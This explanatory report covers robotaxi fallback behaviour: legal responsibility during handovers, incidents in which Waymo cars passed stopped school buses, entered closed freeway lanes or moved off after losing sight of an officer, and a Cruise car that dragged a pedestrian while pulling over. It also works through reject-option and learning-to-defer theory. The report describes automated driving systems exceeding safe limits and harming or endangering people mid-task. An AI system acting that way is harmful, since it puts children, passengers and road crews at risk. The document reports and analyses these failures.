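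On a freeway, a driver approaching a stopped car at 65 mph needs about 150 metres to react and stop with the same firm braking. At night or round a bend, that driver may not see far enough. Stopping on the shoulder is much better than stopping in a lane, so a car that can still drive should usually continue to a shoulder or an exit. This choice does not currently arise for Waymo's cars because the company temporarily restricted its freeway service in November 2026, as AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports.

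Stopping on a rail crossing is especially dangerous because a loaded freight train can need a mile or more to stop. American rules require automatic crossing signals to give at least 20 seconds' warning before a train arrives, and a remote agent might need much of that time to understand the scene. The car should therefore not enter the crossing until there is room for it on the far side. If a fault occurs while the car is on the tracks, it should, if possible, drive the few more metres needed to clear them. Level 3 systems under Regulation 157 avoid the problem because they operate on motorways, which do not have level crossings.

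A robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine may be safe for its passengers and everyone else on the street, but it can delay help for someone in a burning building several blocks away, whom its sensors can't detect. The car has to move, perhaps by reversing or using a driveway, and a remote agent can be very useful. If that fails, someone at the scene has to move it. At a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a stopped Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

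A good fallback needs working brakes, a map of bad places to stop, and a way to account for people outside the car's view.

### Who is legally responsible

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility according to the stage of the handover. The government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

While an approved system is driving, the Act treats the person in the driving seat as a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge that person with offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. The company behind the system, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible to the regulator for how the system behaves. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other things, including insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

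This immunity continues after a takeover request, but only for a set transition period. When the period ends, the person becomes responsible as a driver, even if they have not touched the wheel. The car must still deal safely with a driver who does not respond, so for several seconds a human may be legally responsible for a car that is stopping itself. This gives people a strong reason to respond, but it has no effect on someone who has fainted.

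If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, it must be overseen by a licensed operator, whose duties can include dealing with breakdowns and stopped vehicles. Under the Act, a vehicle is not driving itself while an individual is controlling it, so a remote driver like Tesla's would have no immunity. A remote adviser like Waymo's would leave the software in control, and the companies would remain responsible. People injured while a car is driving itself can claim from its insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

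California has no comparable timetable for a handover. Its vehicle code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the automated system to engage. For years this left police with nobody to ticket when an empty car broke a traffic law. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The same law lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. Injured people still rely mainly on ordinary negligence and product-liability law, so a court may have to decide whether the software, the remote adviser or the company's procedures caused a bad stop.

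## What has happened when cars stopped wrongly or failed to stop?

Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses, acted on a remote worker's wrong answer, dragged an injured woman while pulling over, and blocked streets when many of them needed help at once. Most of these failures hurt nobody, so they barely show up in crash rates. In several cases the car stopped correctly but then moved again too soon.

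### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat stopped for one in Atlanta and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached from a side street, on the side where children were getting off. It turned right to clear the corner of the bus, crossed in front of it near the children, and drove off past the stop arm on the far side.

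Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case". Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

By November 20 the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools had counted six. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed to ask whether Waymo would stop driving in Austin at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district said Waymo refused (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

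Waymo explained the cause in its December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The company began installing a fix on November 5 and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17.

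The violations continued. School Bus Fleet reports that five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on November 5, but those five are weak evidence against the fix because some cars did not have it until November 17. The 20th citation, which the district reported on December 1, is stronger evidence. Others followed in January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on March 25, 2026.

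Waymo's filing links only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than Austin alone had issued, so some of the violations probably had other causes that this fix would not have removed.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA is using the query to investigate why the later incidents happened, and the query is not a finding that the fix failed.

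Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, since the first fix may have left many failures in place over the winter and later changes may then have removed most of them.

Waymo's claim, if complete, is good evidence of improvement in Austin. The district recorded 19 violations between the start of the school year and November 20, 2025, so a drop to none over most of the same period in 2026 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, and Waymo did not say that its cars had stopped passing buses. Bot Mutiny could not verify the claim.

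### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The spring entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed for its first recall over this problem. The autumn entries come from Rivers and from Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report.

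| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or work zones | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | Reviewed it with the April 19 events |
| April 19 | 5 | Limited freeway driving until it had new safeguards |
| May 18 | 7 | Limited freeway driving again, then updated every car by June 29 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Changed the operating domain to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
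| November 9 | 3 | Halted freeway driving and issued a second recall |

In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps. In May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway work zones. Waymo said the software in the May cases had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that recognises cones can still drive through them if its software ranks another hazard as more dangerous. The June update changed that ranking, improved recognition of work zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

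Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a San Francisco work zone in May while police pursued it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Slade said the car sped up and he thought they were going to die. It eventually exited the freeway into a residential area.

The autumn entries came after the June update had reached the whole fleet, and the last three came three days after Waymo tightened its limits. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

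The official dates differ. A DMV spokesman said three cars had entered a work zone on November 5, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, but Waymo's filing has three entries on November 9. There may have been two groups of three, or one date may be wrong.

Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere and on November 19 filed a recall of its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. It reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn events. As of late November it had no permanent fix, and the ban will last until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so for now a person again supervises its cars there and takes over when needed.

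### A police officer out of sight

On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall of all 4,488 cars, over how they respond to people directing traffic. The recall followed a crash on May 8, 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

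A federal crash report, NHTSA (2026), probably describes the same event. It records a crash in Austin at 8 mph with no injuries, but redacts the exact day.

A human driver would normally assume that the officer's instruction still applied after a lorry blocked the view. The software needed a rule that an order to stop remains in force until someone cancels it, even if the person who gave it is out of sight. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, six months after the crash.

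NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes cars that slowed down but did not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas the same month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

When a self-driving car stops and asks for help, what it does next still depends on the answer it gets. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus that stopped to pick up children on a four-lane street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The bus's lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.

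An empty Waymo coming toward the school bus from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it.

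Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. Although other drivers were breaking the law, the Waymo obeyed it until the reply to its query arrived. The Waymo might have stayed where it was if it had not sent the query or had not acted on the reply.

The software followed the bad advice, so one mistaken word cancelled a correct stop. A safer design could require stronger evidence for a "no" than for a "yes", such as a second agent's agreement, because a wrong "no" sends a car past children while a wrong "yes" causes only a short delay.

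The agent was in the United States, where every state has a law about school buses, which also weakens the idea that the main problem is Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet explained the error. The agent may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly, and each cause would need a different remedy.

The NTSB describes a remote agent's role only in the January 12 case. It also mentions a January 14 violation involving a bus on a special-needs route, but doesn't say whether the car asked for help. So nobody outside the investigations can tell how many of the incidents after the November fix came from remote agents' wrong answers. The NTSB's final report should help, but in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months from when the investigation began in January.

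### The Cruise pullover

The most serious harm from a fallback happened in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Together with federal filings, these documents give a fairly complete account of what happened.

A woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street, against the signal, when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but was still travelling at nearly 19 mph when it struck her. It ran over her and then stopped.

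The software detected a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact to clear the lane. The software was not tracking the woman, who was underneath the car. The car drove towards the kerb at up to about 7 mph and dragged her 20 feet, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. It stopped again with her still trapped, and firefighters had to lift it off her. She survived with severe injuries.

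Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. Cruise's car drove on because pulling over is usually right after a minor collision. The crash shows that leaving a traffic lane can be far worse than stopping in it when the software does not know what is under or beside the car, although critics of the minimal risk condition object that a stop in a traffic lane should not count as safe.

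Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. In its filing, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At Waymo's present mileage, a fault that rare would cause such a crash between once every two or three weeks and once every six months.

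Cruise's account of the crash was incomplete. On October 3 its staff told reporters that the car had braked hard before hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her while pulling over. The same day they met state and federal officials and tried to show them a video of the whole event. A poor internet connection interrupted some showings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that the staff had set out to deceive.

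Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on October 24, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid another $500,000.

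The omission mattered because, for three weeks, hundreds of cars carried the software that had made the car pull over, while regulators lacked a clear account of what it had done.

### Other bad places to stop

In a less serious case in San Diego in November 2026, a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks as the crossing gates came down around it, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. The two passengers got out. The empty car then reversed off the tracks through the lowered gate and broke its rear window. Nobody was hurt.

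Once the car was on the tracks, breaking the gate was the right choice. The original mistake was stopping on the tracks, and the transit operator is investigating why the car did so.

Even during an ordinary drop-off, a stopped car can contribute to an injury without hitting anyone. Baron reports that a badly injured cyclist sued Waymo in June 2025. She alleged that one of its cars had pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bicycle lane and that a passenger had opened a door into her path, despite a system meant to prevent this.

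Abrupt stops may hurt people inside the car too. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) mentions injuries to test drivers from sudden braking. The entry is an AI-generated summary and gives no counts, so it is only a reason to look for better records.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at or near intersections and stayed there. The company suspended its service that evening.

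Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California law requires of human drivers, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote agents to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the agents fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

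Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a question from a car, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If cars normally send 20 questions a minute, few cars wait long. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 questions are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait five minutes. Each stationary car may also block others, which slows the whole network further.

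A company can normally employ far fewer remote agents than it has cars because the cars need help at different times. But a power cut, a flood or a large public event gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Average response times on ordinary days are therefore a poor guide to how well remote assistance will work in a crisis.

Hiring more agents would help, but the company would need enough to handle the day with the most requests. It would be cheaper to have the cars send fewer unnecessary requests. Waymo said it would send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should help with the next power cut, but it removes a check that may sometimes have caught a mistake, and it would not help with a different problem that affects many cars at once. CBS News also lists traffic disruption by Waymo cars during San Francisco's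 Fourth of July fireworks in 2026.

### Blocked emergency vehicles

Baron writes that San Francisco's emergency officials and politicians grew angry as robotaxis repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles. More recent cases appear in Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that summarises reporting by TechCrunch.

In August 2025, a grass fire closed part of Interstate 280 near Redwood City. Highway patrol officers told drivers to reverse along the freeway, but a Waymo could not. A remote worker called 911, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a car park. In February 2026, a Waymo drove into an active crime scene in Atlanta, and an emergency worker had to disengage its system. The following month, a police officer in Nashville drove a stalled Waymo out of an intersection.

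These reports show that emergency workers sometimes serve as the last fallback, although that isn't their job. They do not show how often this happens, or whether robotaxis block emergency vehicles more often per mile than human drivers do. To find out, cities would need to record every delay to emergency workers, whether a robotaxi or a human driver caused it, along with its length and any effect on the emergency.

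### Why crash rates miss these failures

Crash rates count only collisions, and most of these failures caused none. Waymo reported in its recall filing that the school-bus fault caused no collisions, and it reported none from the autumn lane closures. A fire engine arriving three minutes late is not counted, even if someone dies as a result. The crash after the officer's hand signal is counted as minor, so it does not affect Waymo's published figures for injuries, airbag deployments or serious harm.

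Dangerous driving that directly harms people should eventually show up in the crash rate. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries is evidence that its cars seldom hit people even when they break a rule. As Waymo noted in its filing, a car that passes a school bus still has working sensors and will usually brake for a child.

But there are too few known violations to show that they are harmless. Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 in autumn 2025. If each had carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of hitting a child, the chance of any such collision would have been about 2.5%. Even if the risk had been 11% each time, there would have been a 5% chance of no collisions.

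Mistakes per mile is also the wrong measure, because cars so rarely meet a stopped school bus or a closed freeway lane that even frequent mistakes in those situations produce a low rate. The share of encounters in which the car does the wrong thing would be a better measure, but Waymo has not published the number of encounters. That share would also need to be compared with the share for human drivers. Five people drove past the bus on January 12, and Waymo's safety board considered human rates of illegal passing before it decided on the December recall.

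### One fault in thousands of cars

When one Waymo car misreads a row of cones, another with the same software is much more likely to make the same mistake than one human driver is to repeat another's.

Suppose ten drivers pass each of 100 lane closures, and 1% of those 1,000 passes end in a closed lane. Human drivers who make mistakes independently would produce about ten entries, mostly at different sites. If a fleet's software instead made every car misread the same closure, all ten entries would happen there. The average risk would be the same, but the road crew at that site would face ten cars instead of one.

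Waymo's record looks more like the second case. All 13 entries in its first freeway recall happened on three days. The confidence intervals for Waymo's crash rates, however, treat each crash as independent. If a new software fault caused several serious crashes in one week, the total could rise far more than those intervals suggest.

Shared software also makes repair much easier, because Waymo owns its fleet and updates it remotely, while an ordinary recall depends on thousands of owners bringing in their cars. Both the school-bus fix and the June freeway fix reached every affected car in under two weeks. An earlier federal investigation, which began in May 2024 with 22 reports, including 17 collisions, closed after Waymo updated its software, according to Baron.

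Installing an update is the quick part. Engineers first have to notice the fault, find its cause and test a correction.

| Fault | First known event | Fix in every affected car | Known events afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a school bus | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA counted |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 11 entries from October 1 |
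| Moving after losing sight of an officer | May 8, 2026 | November 6, 2026 | Too soon to judge |

In the school-bus case, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so it covered about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo had taken the sensible precaution of introducing the faulty release gradually, but most of the fleet already had it by the first known event. A small group of cars may not meet enough school buses to reveal the problem.

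The two older fixes reached every car, but many failures remained. A fix corrects only the cause that engineers have identified, and a car can pass a school bus or enter a closed lane for several reasons. Shared software is therefore a clear advantage when a fault is common and engineers can reproduce its cause, but it is more dangerous when a fault is rare and severe, because thousands of cars may have the fault before anybody sees it.

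A fleet operator can also withdraw all its cars from a situation they handle badly. The narrower limits Waymo set on November 6 failed within three days, but by mid-November it had stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. No authority could keep every careless human driver off the freeway that quickly.

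## When should a system continue, stop or defer to a person?

A self-driving car can usually continue, stop, or defer, which means passing a decision or control to a person. The system should choose the action with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The software's uncertainty alone can't determine the choice, because the person might do worse, the transfer might be dangerous, or the car might have nowhere safe to stop.

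### The rule and a worked example

Suppose a car with a person in the driver's seat comes to roadworks that its software can't interpret. The values below are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary points.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the software mishandles the scene if it continues | 10% |
| *h* | Chance that the person mishandles it after a handover | 40% with 3 s to take over, 2% with 15 s |
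| *L* | Harm if either of them mishandles it | 100 |
| *T* | Danger the transfer adds even if the person makes the right choice, such as a jerk of the wheel | 1 |
| *S* | Danger of standing still, to people in the car and around it | 4 on a city street, 30 in a freeway lane |
| *D* | Cost of delay | 0 for a handover, 1 for a stop |

The expected harm is *pL* for continuing, *hL* + *T* + *D* for handing over, and *S* + *D* for stopping.

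| Situation | Continue | Hand over | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street, 3 s | 10 | 41 | 5 | Stop |
| City street, 15 s | 10 | 3 | 5 | Hand over |
| Freeway lane, 3 s | 10 | 41 | 31 | Continue |
| Freeway lane, 15 s | 10 | 3 | 31 | Hand over |

The software's uncertainty is the same in all four rows. On the street, the car should stop if the driver has three seconds' warning and hand over control if the driver has fifteen. People in simulators need nearly three seconds on average to make their first deliberate input, so a three-second warning is too short for many of them. Handing over is better than stopping on this street only if the person's chance of error is below 4%.

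In a freeway lane, stopping is so dangerous that a car with three seconds to spare should keep going, even with a one-in-ten chance of a mistake. It should also slow down and look for a way out of the lane. If driving to a shoulder and stopping there carried a total danger of 5 points, pulling over would have a penalty of 6 points and become the best choice.

The formula for handing over also applies when the software asks a remote assistant a question. Here *h* is the chance of a wrong answer, *T* is close to zero because the software keeps driving, and *D* grows with the wait. If the car stops to ask, the formula must also include *S*.

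In a real car, the system makes this choice continuously, so slowing down is often a good first step. It reduces the harm of a mistake and gives the person more time, which lowers both *L* and *h*.

### From refusing to answer to choosing who answers

The formal study of this problem began with pattern-recognition systems, such as those that read printed characters, that could reject an input instead of guessing. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when to reject. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) explains that the system should reject an input when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting. If that penalty is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the system should answer only when its best guess is at least 80% likely to be correct.

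Stopping a car resembles Chow's reject option, which lets a classifier decline to decide when an error is too likely. In the example, the penalty is 5 points for stopping on the street and 100 for a mistake. If the car could only continue or stop, it should continue when the probability that continuing is correct is at least 95%. In the freeway lane, where the penalty for stopping is 31 points, the threshold is 69%.

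Chow's rule requires a designer to weigh mistakes and rejections on the same scale, which is difficult when a mistake could injure someone and a rejection could cause a traffic jam. Franc and colleagues studied two alternatives. A designer can set a maximum error rate for the cases the machine keeps and let it keep as many as possible, or set the share it must keep and minimise the errors among them. They proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which is to estimate the risk of each case and reject those above a threshold. A company could therefore start from a tolerable error rate without stating how much worse an injury is than a traffic jam, though its choice would still imply a figure.

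When a system rejects a case, a person usually has to decide it, and a fixed penalty for rejection doesn't account for that person's mistakes. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the system learns from the person's past decisions as well as from the correct answers. In one of their examples, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule might have it pass all of these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to using a fixed penalty when the person's expected loss is the same in every case.

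Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the rule its standard form. If every mistake costs the same and asking is free, the system should defer when

P(person is right | *x*) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right | *x*)

where *x* is everything the machine can observe about the case. They also allow an extra cost for asking. The person's chance of being right must then exceed the machine's by at least that cost, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. In the car example, this is (*T* + *D*)/*L*, or one percentage point.

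Mozannar and Sontag also showed why it can be a mistake to train the machine first and add a deferral rule afterwards. In their example, a person handles one of two groups of cases perfectly, and the machine is too simple to learn both. If the machine is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the first group to the person and become good at the second. This works in an office where someone is always available to answer, but a car that never learned to handle half of its hard cases would be unsafe whenever nobody took over.

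### People who are busy or tired

Both papers assume the person is always available and performs equally well at any hour. Newer work drops those assumptions, usually one at a time.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can answer a question itself or send it to a queue for human experts. Their best policy defers when the model's chance of being right is below

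1 − *M*/*c*

where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M* is the full cost of adding one more question to the queue, including the extra wait for later questions. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10. If *M* is 2 when the queue is empty, the model should defer whenever it is less than 80% likely to be right. If a backlog raises *M* to 6, it should defer only below 40%. A car has another option, because it can stop without asking anybody, but a stopped car may block others and create more questions.

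Another problem for the system in this study is that it can check an answer only if it deferred the question and an expert has dealt with it. If it overestimates its accuracy on some type of question, it stops deferring those questions and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy until it has enough answers. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts were slow, and none when they could answer each question before the next arrived.

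The study assumes that the experts are always right. Remote assistants are not, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed.

People's accuracy also changes over a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that uses a person's recent record to decide whether to defer the next case to them. It beat standard methods in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in those tests were simulated.

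If answering requests tires people, each request can also make the next answer worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses data in which radiologists' recall, the share of real cases they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. A company that sends its remote assistants many unnecessary questions may therefore get worse answers to the necessary ones. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method for cases where experts' skill and availability both change.

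### Confident mistakes

All these rules depend on the machine's estimate of its own chance of error. A machine is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose the software at the roadworks estimates its chance of a mistake at 1% when it is really 20%. It calculates an expected harm of 1 point for continuing and drives on, although the true expected harm is 20 points, compared with 5 for stopping on the street. Overestimating the chance of a mistake is less dangerous, but it makes the car stop or ask a person unnecessarily.

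This weakness has been known for decades. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer.

A system can be well calibrated and still be unable to pick out the cases it should hand to a person. Software that is right 90% of the time and gives 90% confidence to every scene is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't identify the scenes it will get wrong. If a model with 90% accuracy gives its lowest confidence to exactly the cases it gets wrong, handing the least confident 10% to a person leaves no mistakes in the rest. If a model with the same accuracy has confidence unrelated to its mistakes, it will still get about one in ten of the remaining cases wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025)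 measures how far real systems fall short of a perfect ranking, in which every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one.

A common way to correct a model's overconfidence is to rescale its confidence scores without changing their order. Rabanser and Papernot found that this does little to improve the choice of which cases a model should handle. Methods that use richer information about each case, or combine several models, did better. A car needs good ranking to find the doubtful scenes and good calibration to compare the danger of continuing with the danger of stopping.

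Unfamiliar conditions can make both a system's predictions and its confidence in them unreliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used increasingly altered data to test models that analyse images of the Earth's surface. At first, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence made the rest more accurate. As the changes became more severe, that benefit fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, discarding those predictions made the rest less accurate. Deferring low-confidence predictions to a person could not remove the errors that the models were confident about. A self-driving car has several kinds of sensor and a detailed map, so these results don't predict how often it would make such mistakes, but its software could fail in the same way.

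One partial defence is a fixed response that does not depend on the system's confidence. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) examines systems with a preset action for unfamiliar inputs. The limits of a car's operating domain work similarly. In thick fog, for example, the car ends the trip even if its confidence about the road ahead is high. But the software still has to detect unfamiliar conditions, and in some cases where Waymo cars entered closed lanes, it did not recognise the work zone.

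### How a few extra requests overwhelm a team

Making the car request help more often as a precaution works only up to a point if the number of human assistants is fixed.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request takes an agent one minute on average, the team can handle 70 requests a minute, or 1.4 per car per hour. The table uses the Erlang C formula, which is standard in call-centre planning and assumes that requests arrive independently.

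| Requests per car per hour | Requests per minute | Time agents are busy | Long-run average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60 | 86% | 1 s |
| 1.3 | 65 | 93% | 5 s |
| 1.38 | 69 | 99% | 52 s |
| 1.5 | 75 | 100% | No limit: over 4 minutes after the first hour, and growing |

If requests rise from 1.2 to 1.38 per car per hour, each car makes only about one more request every five and a half hours, but the average wait grows from about a second to almost a minute. The calculation underestimates the waits because it assumes all 70 workers are free to answer, and some have other work to do.

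A larger fleet adds to the agents' workload, just as more frequent requests do. With November's fleet of 4,488 cars, a team of 70 agents could have handled only 0.94 requests per car per hour, so a rate per car that was manageable in February would have overwhelmed them. Waymo may well have hired more agents or reduced the number of requests.

Requests for help often arrive together. During the San Francisco power cut, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. If each had sent one question at the same moment, and each question took a minute to answer, 70 agents would have needed about 21 minutes to answer them, even with no requests from other cities.

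The order in which agents help the cars also matters in such a jam. Stanford CIS, the internet-law centre, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to free one car before another could move. Helping the car at the front may do more good than helping the one that has waited longest. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had since introduced a form of triage.

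### Does a better driver know when to ask?

One could argue from Waymo's crash record that the system should decide when people take over, because it has fewer crashes than human drivers and therefore judges situations better.

The premise about crashes is well supported for Waymo's injury crashes on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. It has much less support for other companies, freeways or snow.

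An automated system can crash less often than human drivers without having better judgement. Software never gets drunk or looks at a phone, and it can react quickly to hazards in every direction at once. Those advantages could give it an excellent safety record even if it understood unusual scenes less well than an attentive person does. The record also reflects advice from remote staff and the company's decisions about where its cars may drive.

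An average can also hide poor performance in rare cases. The next table uses invented numbers for a million scenes, of which 1,000 are hard.

| Who decides | Mistakes in 999,000 easy scenes | Mistakes in 1,000 hard scenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Person driving throughout | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| Software, passing hard scenes to someone who is ready | 10 | 20 | 30 |
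| Software, passing hard scenes to someone who takes over too late | 10 | 400 | 410 |

The software alone makes 79% fewer mistakes than the person, although the person is five times better at the hard scenes. Handing those scenes to a person who is ready removes most of the remaining mistakes, but if the person takes over too late, the handovers nearly quadruple the total number of mistakes. The system still makes 21% fewer mistakes than people who drive throughout, so its published record would look good even while its handovers were doing serious harm.

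The human benchmark can't fill this gap, because it measures people who were already driving and so gives no estimate of *h*.

To decide when a person should take over, a system needs abilities that its crash record doesn't measure. It has to predict when it is likely to fail and whether this particular person would do better in the time available. It also has to request help at the right moments without doing so too often. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* lists what is needed to compare how well people and machines detect faults: how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm, how serious the consequences of each outcome are, and how common faults are.

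If few scenes need a person, most of the software's requests for help can be unnecessary, even when it rarely flags a scene by mistake. Suppose one scene in 1,000 needs a person, and the software flags 90% of those scenes but also 1% of the others. In a million scenes, it would make 900 necessary requests and 9,990 unnecessary ones, and miss 100 scenes where it should have asked. About eleven of every twelve requests would be unnecessary. The crash rate would include only the missed scenes that ended in a collision, and would not count the unnecessary requests.

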